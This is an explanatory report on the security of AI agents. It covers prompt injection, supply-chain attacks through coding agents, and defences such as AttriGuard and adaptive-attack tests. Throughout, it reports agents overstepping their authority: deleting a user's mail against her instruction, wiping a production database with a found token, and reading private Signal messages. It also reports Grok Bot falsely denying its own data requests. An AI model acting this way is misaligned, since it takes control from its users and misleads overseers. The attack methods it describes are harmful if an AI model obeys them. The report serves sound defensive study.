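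In a build system, attackers can target the agent's own key. Claude Marketplaces' *Auto mode becomes Claude Code's default* (2026) reports a flaw, CVE-2026-54316, through which a GitHub issue could leak a Claude Code key one character at a time, using the public download counter on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Anyone can read that counter, so an agent can reveal a secret through its downloads, much as ZombieAgent did with a list of web addresses.

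The coding agent Cline was attacked through its build system in February 2026. According to Crosley (2026), in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, the attacker opened a GitHub issue and shipped malware in Cline's next release. Cline's developers had set up an agent to sort new issues, and it could run commands. The attacker used it to tamper with files that the release system also used, and so obtained a publishing key. The altered release installed OpenClaw on users' computers without asking them. OpenClaw is a legitimate program, so "malware" is slightly harsh, but the attacker could have installed any other program.

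In a supply-chain attack, an attacker reaches many victims by altering software they already trust. In August 2025, attackers published altered versions of Nx, a popular tool for building JavaScript projects, that used the AI agents on victims' own machines. The altered versions ran a script during installation that checked for Claude Code, Google's Gemini command-line tool and Amazon's Q. If the script found one, it started the agent with approvals switched off and prompted it, in plain English, to search for files likely to hold keys and cryptocurrency wallets. The script then posted what it had gathered to a public page in the victim's own GitHub account.

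The Nx attackers could already run code without the agent. Using it to search saved them from writing their own search program, which security software might have recognised. In the Cline attack, the agent itself gave the attacker access, because it turned a stranger's bug report into commands.

### A hostile environment without instructions

Anthropic commissioned an outside test of Claude Code running Opus 5 in auto mode, where a classifier decides whether to allow each action so the user doesn't have to. Willison notes that auto mode became the default for new sessions on most plans on 14 August 2026. According to Crosley, the testers ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. The attack success rate was 0.00%.

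If the 720 runs were independent, this result would put the true success rate for attacks of those kinds below about 0.4%, with 95% confidence. But ten runs of the same scenario are likely to resemble each other, and if each scenario counts only once, the limit rises to about 4%. Either figure is far better than what Rehberger found a year earlier, when the coding agent Devin had no protection against injected commands. The test doesn't measure the rate for attacks unlike the 72 it included.

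On 26 August Rehberger published an example. Claude tried to fetch a file from a website, and the site returned an error about the file's format. Claude then downloaded the file with another tool, as a programmer would. The file was an archive containing encoded data, a program to decode it, and a few other files. Claude sensibly refused to run the unfamiliar program. It wrote its own decoder and ran it in the folder where the archive had been unpacked.

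The decoder used a standard Python module that loads another standard module by name. Python looks for modules in the program's own folder first, and one of the attacker's files there had the same name as the second module. Python therefore loaded the attacker's code, which downloaded and ran more malware.

The main version of the attack worked in three of five runs. A second version worked in three of five runs with one configuration and four of five with another. These ten successes in 15 runs show that the attack is practical, but as Rehberger says, the samples are too small to give a general success rate. In a few runs, Claude detected the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked Claude's command. A classifier that judges one action at a time can misclassify shutting down a program during a clean-up as sabotage.

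Willison (2026) first presented this as a way around Anthropic's defences against prompt injection. A reader then pointed out that Claude had not followed any malicious instruction, and Willison agreed, calling it a "confused environment attack". The attacker arranged the files so that a reasonable action had a harmful result, and a human programmer could be tricked in the same way.

Whether this attack counts as prompt injection depends on the definition. The definition used by He and colleagues includes it, because it requires only that the attacker altered a tool's result and achieved their goal. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* requires an instruction in outside content, which would exclude this attack. The narrower definition is more useful to someone choosing a defence. A model that perfectly separated instructions from data would still have run the decoder, and a filter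 that looks for planted commands would have found none. Isolating the machine would have limited the damage in both kinds of attack.

Anthropic closed Rehberger's report as "informative". It described auto mode as a convenience backed by a best-effort classifier, and said the real protection comes from isolating the computer and controlling its network traffic. Rehberger finds this hard to reconcile with publicity about a 0.00% success rate. Crosley thinks the answer was honest but that Anthropic should not have presented the figure as a property of the product. That seems right, since the rate was measured on 72 scenarios and may not hold for others. In early September, Anthropic released versions of Claude Code that narrowed what auto mode approves, but it did not claim in the release notes that the changes would stop Rehberger's attack.

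### Insecure code and invented packages

A coding agent can also create a security problem when nobody is attacking it. Models learn from public code, much of which contains security flaws, and a flawed program often works well in ordinary use. For example, if a user asks for a page that searches a customer database, the agent might write one that is open to SQL injection. The page would find the right customers and pass the user's tests, and the flaw would appear only when someone attacked the page.

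Insecure code can stay in use for years and harm people who never dealt with the agent, whereas an accidental deletion does its damage immediately and usually to the person who gave the task. Programmers make the same mistakes, as the flaws behind ChatMate show, so an agent's code should be compared with the code a person would have written. But an agent can produce code faster than its user can read it, and users who can't program can't review it at all. An agent can help by checking its own code for flaws, if the user thinks to ask or the maker has built in that step.

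Agents sometimes invent package names. A model predicts likely text, and a likely package name may not belong to a real package. Normally the installation fails and the agent tries something else. However, models often invent the same name repeatedly, so an attacker can find out which names come up, register one and wait for an agent to install it. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

In early 2024 the researcher Bar Lanyado tested the idea by registering an empty package under a name that chatbots kept suggesting. It had more than 30,000 downloads in about three months. A person usually had to copy and run the suggested command then, but a coding agent can now invent the name and install the package in the same task. Just installing a package can be enough to run an attacker's code, as happened with Nx.

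Current agents can search a package library before they install anything, which catches names that nobody has registered. A search doesn't catch a name that an attacker has registered, because the package then exists. The agent would have to check how old the package is, who published it and whether established projects use it. A company can instead restrict its agents to reviewed packages, but its programmers then have to wait for a review whenever they need a new one.

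## Unauthorised actions without an attacker

An assistant can take actions its user has not permitted, such as deleting files, spending money or opening private messages, even when nobody has tried to trick it. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) studies one form of this, in which an agent widens its own authority over several steps while pursuing the user's goal. The agent may open data or use tools without permission, do more than the user asked, or continue after the time for the task has passed.

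An action can be unauthorised without causing damage. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, imagine a user called Emily who asks an agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent does so, but also archives several threads and deletes a few promotions. Emily loses nothing important, so a safety test that measures only harm would pass the agent, even though it made decisions she had kept for herself.

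### Slips, misread requests and hijacks

The request to find an invoice and add its due date to the calendar could go wrong in four ways:

| Failure | What happens | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Slip in execution | The assistant enters 12 June instead of 21 June | It attempted the right action and got a detail wrong |
| Misread request | The assistant enters the date from another supplier's invoice | It misunderstood which invoice the user meant |
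| Unauthorised action | The assistant enters the right date, then pays the invoice | It added an action the user had not permitted |
| Hijack | The assistant forwards private mail to a stranger | An attacker planted an instruction in an email |

More careful reading would prevent the slip, and asking the user would clear up the misunderstanding. The payment is different because the assistant understood the request and completed it, then went beyond it.

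A misread request can be hard to tell from an unauthorised action. If the user had written "deal with this invoice", paying it would be a reasonable reading, and the user might be annoyed to find only a calendar entry. People also leave many limits unstated because a human helper would know them.

An account's permissions can allow actions that the user hasn't authorised. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) describes companies where several agents share the same systems. The companies grant permissions by role, which changes slowly, but assign work by task, which can change every hour. An agent may therefore be able to alter something another agent is responsible for. Likewise, an assistant that can read a whole mailbox can open a medical letter while looking for an invoice, even though the user hasn't asked it to.

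### Excessive agency

OWASP, the security organisation, uses the term "excessive agency" for giving an AI application more power than it needs. It names three causes:

- **Excessive functionality:** the assistant has tools that its job doesn't require, such as a delete tool in a product that only summarises mail.
- **Excessive permissions:** a tool has more access than it needs, such as an access token that allows sending when the assistant only has to read.
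- **Excessive autonomy:** the application carries out high-impact actions without an independent check.

These are faults in how a product is built or set up, whereas the four failures in the table happen during a particular run. Each of those failures does more harm in a product with excessive agency. For example, the mail assistant needs a delete tool before a slip can destroy the wrong message or an attacker can destroy all of them.

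The causes OWASP lists explain how much damage an assistant can do better than they explain why it oversteps. An assistant that needs to send one email can send a second, unauthorised one with the same tool and permission, and only a check on the individual message would catch it.

### Three cases of lost data

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue connected the AI agent OpenClaw to her real email account. Yue is director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, where she works on making AI systems do what people intend. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), she asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". It began deleting messages. She used her phone to tell it to stop, but it continued until she ran to the computer hosting it.

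The same arrangement had worked for weeks on a test inbox, but Yue's real inbox was much larger. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, and when it reaches that limit, the application typically replaces older parts with a summary. Her rule appears to have been lost at this stage, while the request to sort the mail remained.

Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction not to act without approval. It replied that it did and that it had violated the instruction. This is weak evidence against the explanation that the instruction was missing from its context, because Yue's question had just put it back there, and a model can produce a convincing confession from the question alone.

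This was an unauthorised action because Yue had forbidden what the agent did. In OWASP's terms, the main cause was excessive autonomy. Her rule existed only as a sentence in the agent's context, and no software blocked deletions until she approved them. The agent also had excessive permissions, since it needed only read access to make suggestions. Yue's weeks of testing were a sensible precaution, although she called the incident a "rookie mistake". The tests didn't reveal the problem because the test inbox was too small to cause it.

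In April 2026 a coding agent took seconds to delete the production database of PocketOS, a small software company, which held the live data its customers depended on. According to the founder, Jer Crane, the agent had been working in a separate test environment when it ran into a problem with its credentials. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume, wrongly assuming that this would affect only the test environment.

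The agent's wrong assumption about the volume was a serious slip, but it could make that slip only because it had already acted without authorisation by using a token that nobody had given it for this task. The token also had excessive permissions, because the company had created it for a much more modest purpose than deleting databases. A human programmer could have made the same wrong assumption, but would have been more likely to pause before using a token found in an unrelated file.

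Coding agents have also deleted too much in tests. SmarterArticles describes *Overeager Coding Agents*, a study led by Yubin Qu of Griffith University, in which Claude Code received a harmless request to clean up a project. It removed every file it found, including the only copy of a credentials file for a live system. The user had authorised some deletion, but the agent didn't recognise the limits of that permission.

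The law professor William Baude lost lecture notes to an AI agent in November 2026 and later recovered them. Whether such a loss is a slip or an unauthorised action depends on what the user asked the agent to do. It is a slip if the agent was asked to clear out old drafts and removed the current notes by mistake, but unauthorised if it was asked only to reformat the notes. Recovering the notes doesn't change what the user had allowed, but it matters a great deal to the user, which is a good reason to keep backups where an agent can't reach them.

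### How often agents overstep in tests

Zhang and colleagues, at institutions including Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon University, have produced the most detailed measurements of this problem so far. They collected 44 real cases from news reports, online forums, research and legal documents, then used language models to help turn them into 286 tasks, of which 44 came directly from the cases and 242 were variations. The tasks covered ten areas, including office work, travel, finance and healthcare.

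For each task, the researchers wrote down the user's instruction, what would count as completing the task, and one or more specific actions that would go beyond it. In one task, the user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and lets it consult a forum. The unauthorised action is to post on the forum from the user's account. One agent published sensitive code in a forum reply, then gave the user the correct fix.

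The agents worked in a sandbox with simulated services. The researchers left the unauthorised action technically possible, as it often is in real products, and made sure the agent could complete the task without it. A language model played the user. It answered only when the agent asked something, and it refused any action on the forbidden list. Each run had a limit of five minutes and 35 turns.

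The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 5, GLM 5.3, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash at low and high reasoning effort. They ran each model in three harnesses, the programs that manage a model's loop of tool calls. They ran 286 tasks in each of the 24 combinations, for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents took at least one of the forbidden actions in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol in its best combination to 26.6% for GLM 5.3 in its worst.

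The 19.2% includes hijacks, because 118 of the 286 tasks contained a planted malicious instruction or a forged approval. The other 168 contained only ordinary pressures. In 87 pairs of tasks that differed only in the kind of pressure, agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressure and 17.6% under malicious pressure. The 23.5% is more relevant here, though it comes from only part of the test.

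The comparison shows that a model can become fairly good at resisting planted instructions and still exceed its user's wishes. It doesn't show that attackers are the smaller danger, because the malicious texts were fixed in advance and a real attacker could keep rewriting them. An attacker also picks the action that does the most damage, whereas an agent that oversteps by itself may do something trivial.

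The pressures on the agent were ordinary. Some instructions were vague about where to stop, and some tasks had an urgent item next to the one the user had mentioned. In other tasks, an old instruction remained in memory after the circumstances had changed, or the permitted method took more steps than a forbidden shortcut. In others, as in Yue's case, there was so much material that the agent could lose an early detail that set the limit.

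The ability to finish a task was separate from the ability to stay within its limits. Agents overstepped in 19.1% of the runs they completed, almost the same as the overall rate. GLM 5.3 finished about 95% of its tasks but had some of the highest rates of unauthorised action. In one run, Gemini 3.8 Flash had to find a sales target in its own workspace. It searched the user's home directory, read a private finance file and ran out of steps before completing the task.

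Overall, agents overstepped about as often at high reasoning effort (19.1%) as at low effort (19.3%). The rate varied somewhat by harness. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in about 14% of runs in two harnesses and 19% in the third, so a user can't judge an agent by its model alone.

The agents were not much more careful when the forbidden action would do direct harm. In 91 matched pairs, they overstepped in 17.9% of runs when the action was harmful and 20.8% when it wasn't. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, although SmarterArticles presents it as a finding that agents overstep more often when no harm follows.

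Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for agents that didn't. The difference doesn't prove that asking prevents unauthorised actions, because agents may ask more often when the limits are easier to notice. The simulated user was also unusually reliable, since it always refused what it should refuse. Claude Sonnet 5, which asked most often, still overstepped in 25.1% of the runs under ordinary pressure in the matched pairs.

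Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to exceed its authority in one of them. This claim goes further than their evidence, because every task in the test contained something to tempt or confuse the agent, and most everyday tasks presumably don't. But they counted only the actions they had listed in advance, so an agent that overstepped in some other way passed. The tasks were also short, so the test may have missed problems that appear after days of work.

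Some of the judgements are debatable too. Another language model, Claude Opus 5.5, checked each run for forbidden actions, and its judgement matched a human's in 97 of 100 sampled runs. In one of the disagreements, the user had asked an AI agent to send a booking agent the dates of some performances, and the AI also sent the venues, cities and ticket tiers. The human thought this exceeded the request, while the model classed the extra details as useful context.

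### A count of public incidents

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* reviews public incident reports and counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. The problem therefore extends well beyond a few famous accidents. But Cyera sells security products, including one called Agent Guardian, so it benefits if companies worry about their agents.

Public reports are also a biased sample. A deleted database attracts attention, and the company may have to explain it to customers. Few people would write about an assistant that archived the wrong newsletter, and many companies would rather keep a serious failure quiet. The 188 cases therefore can't show which failures are most common. They also can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without trouble. The 44 cases behind the Northeastern and Carnegie Mellon test have a similar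 bias, as its researchers acknowledge.

An agent can also cause damage without an attacker or an unauthorised action, for example by misreading a request or editing the right file badly.

### Muse and private messages

Meta launched Muse in September 2026 as an agent that would help people without waiting for instructions, and it had more than 10 million downloads by mid-November. In the Reuters article *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface*, Paul (2026) reviewed more than two dozen internal posts in which Meta employees described unwanted actions by Muse. Muse reminded one employee to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service, although she wrote that she had not given it access to other apps.

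Signal's encryption protects a message as it travels between phones. Once the message arrives, the phone may display it in a notification, where any app with permission to read notifications can read it. A colleague of the employee found that Muse had this permission by default on Android phones.

Reuters tested the explanation with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a research organisation. On an Android phone, Muse retrieved Signal messages through notifications. On an Apple laptop, it used screenshots and tools intended for people with disabilities. Neither method used the connector through which Meta says users control access to their apps. The same requests failed on an iPhone.

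The testers asked Muse to read the messages, whereas the employee's reminder came without a request, so the tests confirm that Muse could reach Signal but not how often it did so unprompted. Meta's spokesperson, Daniel Roberts, called the examples "isolated incidents" and said that Muse can reach other apps only through permissions that users explicitly grant. That may be technically true, but someone who lets an app see notifications may not realise that this includes the text of private conversations.

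Business Today's *Meta’s Muse AI raises privacy concerns after accessing Signal messages* reports a stronger complaint from the technology writer Jason Aten, who said Muse read messages on his Mac after he had explicitly denied it permission. Meta called this a bug. If so, the software failed to apply a limit the user had set, and the model's judgement was not necessarily at fault.

The Straits Times' *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*, which carries more of the Reuters investigation, reports that Muse booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without an employee's permission, a clear unauthorised action. UA.News' *Meta employees reported possible access by Muse AI agent to Signal chats* reports that, according to another tester, Muse mistakenly signed his dog up for insurance at $888 a month instead of the previous $200. If he had asked Muse to arrange insurance, it made a slip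 or misread his request rather than acting without authorisation.

A third employee was chatting with Muse about fishing when it gave him two bank balances. He had never discussed his bank accounts with it and feared that the figures were someone else's. Roberts said that many such messages were hallucinations, in which the model makes up information, and that Meta had already dealt with them. Paul could not establish whether the balances were real. If they were invented, Muse gave a false answer, and if they were real, information leaked between accounts. Neither would require the agent to exceed its instructions.

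Meta also told Ars Technica that its employees test versions of Muse with features that the public doesn't have. The employees' posts may therefore make Muse look worse than it would in ordinary use. The posts come largely from a group set up to report problems, so they can't show how common the problems are. The behaviour also occurs outside consumer products. OpenAI and Anthropic found that their agents had broken into other companies' systems during tests in 2026.

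### Grok Bot's background checks

Grok Bot is a workplace assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI. In November 2026 the security company NewCore reported that two Grok Bots on its employees' accounts had made 31 unprompted requests to connected services over five days. NewCore's *xAI's Grok Bot Reached for Corporate Data Unprompted, Then Said It Hadn't* (2026) lists Gmail, Google Calendar, Slack, GitHub and Notion among the services. Some requests came while the owner's laptop was closed.

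NewCore sends its employees' agent requests through a gateway, a program that can hold a request until the owner approves it by phone. None of the 31 requests reached the data. NewCore sells this gateway, and its announcement recommends that other companies use one, so it had a commercial reason to make the behaviour sound alarming. But xAI's support team confirmed the central finding, saying the requests came from a built-in feature that checks in on the user's behalf and that neither users nor administrators could turn it off.

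Accounts differ on what the owner had refused. UA.News' *Grok Bot AI agent sent 31 data access requests without user commands* states that an employee told the bot four times not to act independently. In NewCore's more detailed account, the owner declined four offers of recurring check-ins in one afternoon. Cybernews' *Grok Bot kept trying to access company data* quotes the bot's reply: "I won't set that up, and I'll stop offering recurring check-ins." The next morning, the bot tried every application it had ever been connected to.

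The background checks were a separate feature that xAI's servers started, so the bot could have kept its promise about the check-ins it had offered. But the owner would reasonably have thought that refusing one meant refusing both. The excessive autonomy came from xAI's design, so even a model that followed the owner's chat instructions perfectly would not have prevented it. In Yue's case, by contrast, the agent had received a clear rule and then appears to have lost it.

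When the owner asked about the requests, the bot said it had made none. NewCore calls this a denial, but the background checks didn't appear in the chat history, so the model answering the question may have had no record of them. The answer was still false, which shows that an assistant's own account of its actions is a poor substitute for a log kept by other software.

NewCore contacted xAI's support team on 4 November, and on 12 November xAI added a setting that lets a company's administrators turn the checks off. They remain on by default. xAI's documentation had mentioned that a bot could check in by itself, but not that it would read data from connected applications. xAI did not reply to questions from Ars Technica.

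A chatbot can also disclose information that the user has allowed it to see. Cybernews reports that in October a technology executive connected Grok Bot to his bank account and later found that it had posted his banking information in a company Slack channel. He had presumably not authorised it to share the information.

Background checks also make attacks like EchoLeak easier, because the agent may come across the attacker's email without any question from the user.

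## Training models and filters to resist prompt injection

A developer can train a model to ignore planted instructions, can scan text before the model reads it, or can check the model's tool calls for signs that an attack has worked. All these defences depend on software interpreting text correctly, so none is guaranteed to work. They can stop most attacks in a test, but the share they stop depends heavily on how hard the testers try to get past them.

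### AgentDojo

Researchers often test defences on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks that Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024. It imitates an office workspace, a Slack chat, a travel service and a bank. The assistant gets an ordinary task, and one of the tool results it reads contains planted instructions to do something else, such as send money to the attacker. A program then checks whether the assistant did the user's task and whether it did the attacker's. The version that He and colleagues used has 96 ordinary tasks, which they paired with attackers' goals to make 944 test cases.

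The main measure is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that achieve their goal. This rate can mislead on its own, because an assistant that refused to read any email would score a perfect 0%. Researchers therefore also count how many ordinary tasks the assistant completes, both with and without an attack.

The wording of the planted text greatly affects how often an attack succeeds. Against Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with no added defence, text telling the assistant to ignore its previous instructions succeeded in 1.5% of cases, while text made to look like an important message from the user succeeded in 33%. He and colleagues suspect that developers have trained recent models on the first kind of attack because it is so well known. Testing only that kind would make the model seem nearly safe.

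### Training the model

To teach a model to rank instructions by source, a developer prepares many examples in which the sources conflict. In one, the user might ask for a summary of an email that contains an order to forward the whole inbox. The developer then adjusts the model to make it more likely to summarize the email and less likely to obey it. The examples must also include outside text that the model should act on, or the model will learn to ignore too much. OpenAI researchers published this method in 2024 as the "instruction hierarchy".

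Other methods train the model more directly on simulated attacks. SecAlign gives the model pairs of answers to the same prompt containing an attack, one that does the user's task and one that obeys the attacker, and trains it to prefer the first. In a study by He and colleagues, SecAlign and an earlier method, StruQ, each cut the success rates of two standard attacks on a small version of Meta's Llama model from 11% and 17% to zero. But the share of ordinary tasks the model completed fell from 35% to 24% after SecAlign and to 18% after StruQ.

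A later version, MetaSecAlign, did much better on a larger Llama model. It cut the success rate of the same two attacks from about 20% to 0.8%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed rose from 60% to 78%. That rise was mostly because the original model often made small errors in its tool calls, such as leaving out a bracket, which the extra training happened to correct. The result shows that security training needn't make a model less useful, though a model that already wrote its tool calls correctly would have gained less.

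### Filters

A filter checks outside text before it enters the model's context. Some filters are small classifiers, like the ones in Copilot that failed to stop EchoLeak.

A classifier can also block too much. One called PIGuard reduced the average success rate of four standard attacks on Gemini from 17% to 0.9%, but the assistant then completed only 35% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 58% without the filter. When there was an attack, it completed 13%, compared with 43% for an assistant with no defence. PIGuard stopped attacks largely by withholding material that the user's task needed. Even if a much more accurate filter wrongly blocked only 1% of genuine messages, someone who receives 100 emails a day would have about one a day hidden from their assistant.

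PromptArmor is simpler. It asks a general-purpose language model to remove any planted instructions from the text. In the same test it let through 0.5% of attacks and lowered the completion rate for ordinary tasks by only three percentage points, a better result than most of the specially trained classifiers achieved. To He and colleagues, this is another sign that the standard attacks were already in language models' training data.

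The easiest defence is to change the prompt. A developer can put special marks around outside text, or repeat the user's request after it. Neither helped Gemini much. Without either defence, the fake message from the user succeeded in 33% of cases, compared with 35% with the marks and 28% with the repeated request.

### Checking what caused a tool call

He and colleagues designed AttriGuard to check the assistant's actions, without trying to recognise malicious wording. It tests whether the model would still make a tool call if the text it had read were less commanding. In the invoice example, with a planted order to forward the user's mail, it would work like this:

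1. The model reads the invoice and proposes a tool call that forwards the mail.
2. AttriGuard makes a copy of the context. The user's request and the assistant's earlier actions stay the same, but another language model rewrites the tool results. Structured data becomes plain sentences, and "You should send the report" becomes "The text states that the report should be sent."
3. The assistant's model chooses its next action again, this time from the copy.
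4. If it makes the same call with the same details, AttriGuard lets the original call go ahead. If it uses the same tool with different details, a language model judges whether the original call fits the user's request. If it doesn't use that tool, AttriGuard blocks the call and tells the assistant to get on with the user's task.

The calendar entry should remain in this test because the user asked for it. The forwarding call should disappear because it was prompted only by an order that now reads like a description. AttriGuard keeps the earlier actions fixed so that a difference between the two runs is likely to come from the rewriting rather than from chance differences in the model's planning.

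He and colleagues express the idea as a quantity called the control effect. For a tool call *c*, it is

log *p*(*c*) − log *p*₀(*c*)

where *p* is the probability of the call given the original tool results, and *p*₀ is its probability if those results supplied facts but had no power to steer the model. Suppose the planted order raises the chance of a forwarding call from 0.1% to 90%. The control effect is then log 900, or about 6.8. If the calendar entry has a 95% chance either way, its control effect is zero. Companies that sell access to models often don't reveal these probabilities, so AttriGuard uses the second run as a rough substitute.

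An assistant could avoid the second run by working only from the rewritten text, but rewriting can lose a date or an amount that the task needs. When He and colleagues tried this with GPT-4.1-mini, it completed 62% of ordinary tasks, down from 71%. Stronger rewriting also stopped more attacks. When AttriGuard only turned structured data into sentences, 12% of attacks got through, and when it also removed language addressed to the reader, none did.

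AttriGuard stopped all four standard attacks on every model in the AgentDojo tests, but it slowed the assistant, with an average task on Gemini taking 32 seconds instead of 11. It checks only tool calls, so it would miss planted text that persuades the assistant to recommend a product. In their tests, He and colleagues left out 62 of the 944 cases because they involved attacks of this kind or tasks in which the user had handed the decision to the outside text. Because the rewriter and the judge are themselves language models, an attacker can try to mislead them too.

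### Attacks that adapt to the defence

Developers usually test their own defences against existing attacks, but a real attacker can study a defence before attacking it. *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tested twelve published defences against jailbreaking and prompt injection, using adaptive attacks revised for each defence. Developers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the twelve defences. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

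He and colleagues adapted one of the methods from that work to test AttriGuard and competing defences. A program kept a varied collection of planted texts. A language model rewrote the most promising ones, and the program tried each new version on the assistant and scored the result. The attacker knew how the defence worked and could see which tool calls it had blocked. The researchers chose 61 AgentDojo cases at random and allowed the attacker 200 attempts at each.

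| Defence on Gemini 2.5 Flash | How it works | Ordinary tasks completed | Success of standard attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No added protection | 58% | 17% | Not tested |
| PIGuard | Classifier scans outside text | 35% | 0.9% | 52% |
| PromptArmor | Language model removes planted instructions | 54% | 0.5% | 30% |
| MELON | Second run without the user's request | 54% | 0.3% | 82% |
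| AttriGuard | Second run with weakened outside text | 67% | 0% | 7% |

MELON had one of the best results against standard attacks but the worst against adaptive ones. It runs the assistant again without the user's request and treats any tool call that appears in both runs as caused by planted text. An attacker who knows this can write an instruction that takes effect only when the user has asked for something, so the bad call doesn't appear in the second run. MetaSecAlign, which relies on training, didn't hold up well either. It let through 25% of adaptive attacks, compared with under 2% of standard attacks in these cases.

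AttriGuard's 7% is four of the 61 cases, and on Llama it was six cases. Allowing 500 attempts instead of 200 raised MELON's failure rate to 90% but left AttriGuard's unchanged. This result is impressive, but it comes from AttriGuard's own designers, who tested one kind of automated attack. Nasr and colleagues also used human attackers, who might find weaknesses in AttriGuard that the automated attack missed.

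He and his colleagues consider an attacker with this much knowledge unlikely in practice, because a stranger can't see inside someone else's conversation. But an attacker can open an account with the same product and practise on it, and then needs only one attempt on the victim. The researchers who found ReLeak worked in much the same way, using AI agents to write prompts and test them against Copilot.

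### LivePI

AgentDojo's bank and mailbox are simulations, so it can't reveal faults in how a real product handles a real message. In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) tested a real OpenClaw assistant on a rented server, with a Gmail account, accounts on three chat services, a web browser and a cryptocurrency wallet holding a small balance. The attackers' goals included forwarding a summary of the inbox, switching off the server's firewall and sending money from the wallet. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the planted text had affected the assistant and the attackers' goal had been achieved, which they checked in sent mail, payment records and system settings.

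They ran 169 cases on each of five models. The percentages show how many attacks succeeded:

| Where the planted text was | Cases | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Kimi K2.5 | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 15 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Email | 50 | 2% | 20% | 12% | 6% | 6% |
| Files on the server | 50 | 0% | 34% | 30% | 12% | 50% |
| Code repository | 4 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
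| Public tutorial page | 50 | 0% | 0% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| All | 169 | 10.7% | 27.2% | 29.6% | 16.6% | 27.8% |

The group chat attacks succeeded because OpenClaw gave messages from anyone in the group the same label as the user's own requests, so even a stranger who could not message the assistant privately could give it orders. Training a model to rank sources does not help if the model receives the wrong label. This fault accounted for 15 of the 18 successful attacks on Claude Opus 4.6. Without the group chats, the overall attack success rate would have been about 2% for Claude Opus 4.6 but still about 20% for GPT-5.3-Codex.

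The totals in the bottom row therefore depend on the mix of cases, and a user who never adds an assistant to a group chat faces a different risk. Zhao and colleagues ran each case once, so small differences between models may be due to chance. Only four cases involved code repositories, which is enough to show a serious weakness but too few to measure how large it is.

Zhao and colleagues also built a defence that combined a filter with rules about which tool calls could go ahead. It stopped every attack when they reran the test on GPT-5.3-Codex, and it interrupted only nine of 899 tool calls in ordinary work. But they had written seven of the rules to protect the things their own test attacked, such as the wallet, so the test may overstate how well the defence would work against other attacks. They say the result doesn't show general protection.

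### How repeated attempts add up

A developer may report that an attack succeeds 1% of the time, but an attacker can try again at almost no cost. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and no attempt affects any other. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

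If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The attacker therefore has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

Real attempts don't follow this formula closely. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in a test by the security firm Gray Swan, strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. For a success rate of 4.7% per attempt, the formula predicts 38% with ten attempts and more than 99% with 100.

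The formula overestimates the attacker's success because some targets are harder than others. If an attack has a 2% chance of working on half of the tasks in a test and no chance on the rest, the average is 1%. After 100 attempts at each task, the attacker will have succeeded on only about 43% of them, and more attempts can never raise that above half. The formula can also overestimate success when attempts resemble each other, because a model that has learned to recognise one fake message from the user will probably recognise a slightly reworded copy.

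The formula can also underestimate the risk, because an attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance on the tenth attempt than on the first. The risk is lower than predicted if a company notices the early attempts and blocks the sender or changes its filter before the later ones arrive.

Attempts on different people also tend to succeed or fail together, because so many people use the same few models. If 1% of attempts succeed overall and a million users receive the same planted email, it might fail for almost all of them, or it might be one of the few that work and succeed on a very large number of mailboxes at once. The 1% rate therefore doesn't mean that about 10,000 users will lose data.

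### What the developers report

Model makers publish test results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. One of the few comparisons across companies comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which reports results on a Gray Swan benchmark for indirect prompt injection. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the figures for an attacker with 15 attempts:

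| Model | Maker | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |

The rate for Opus 5 was 0.2% with a single attempt. The comparison predates Anthropic's Opus 5.5, released in September, as well as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that it did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test reported, but that it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as more resistant than Opus 5, without qualification.

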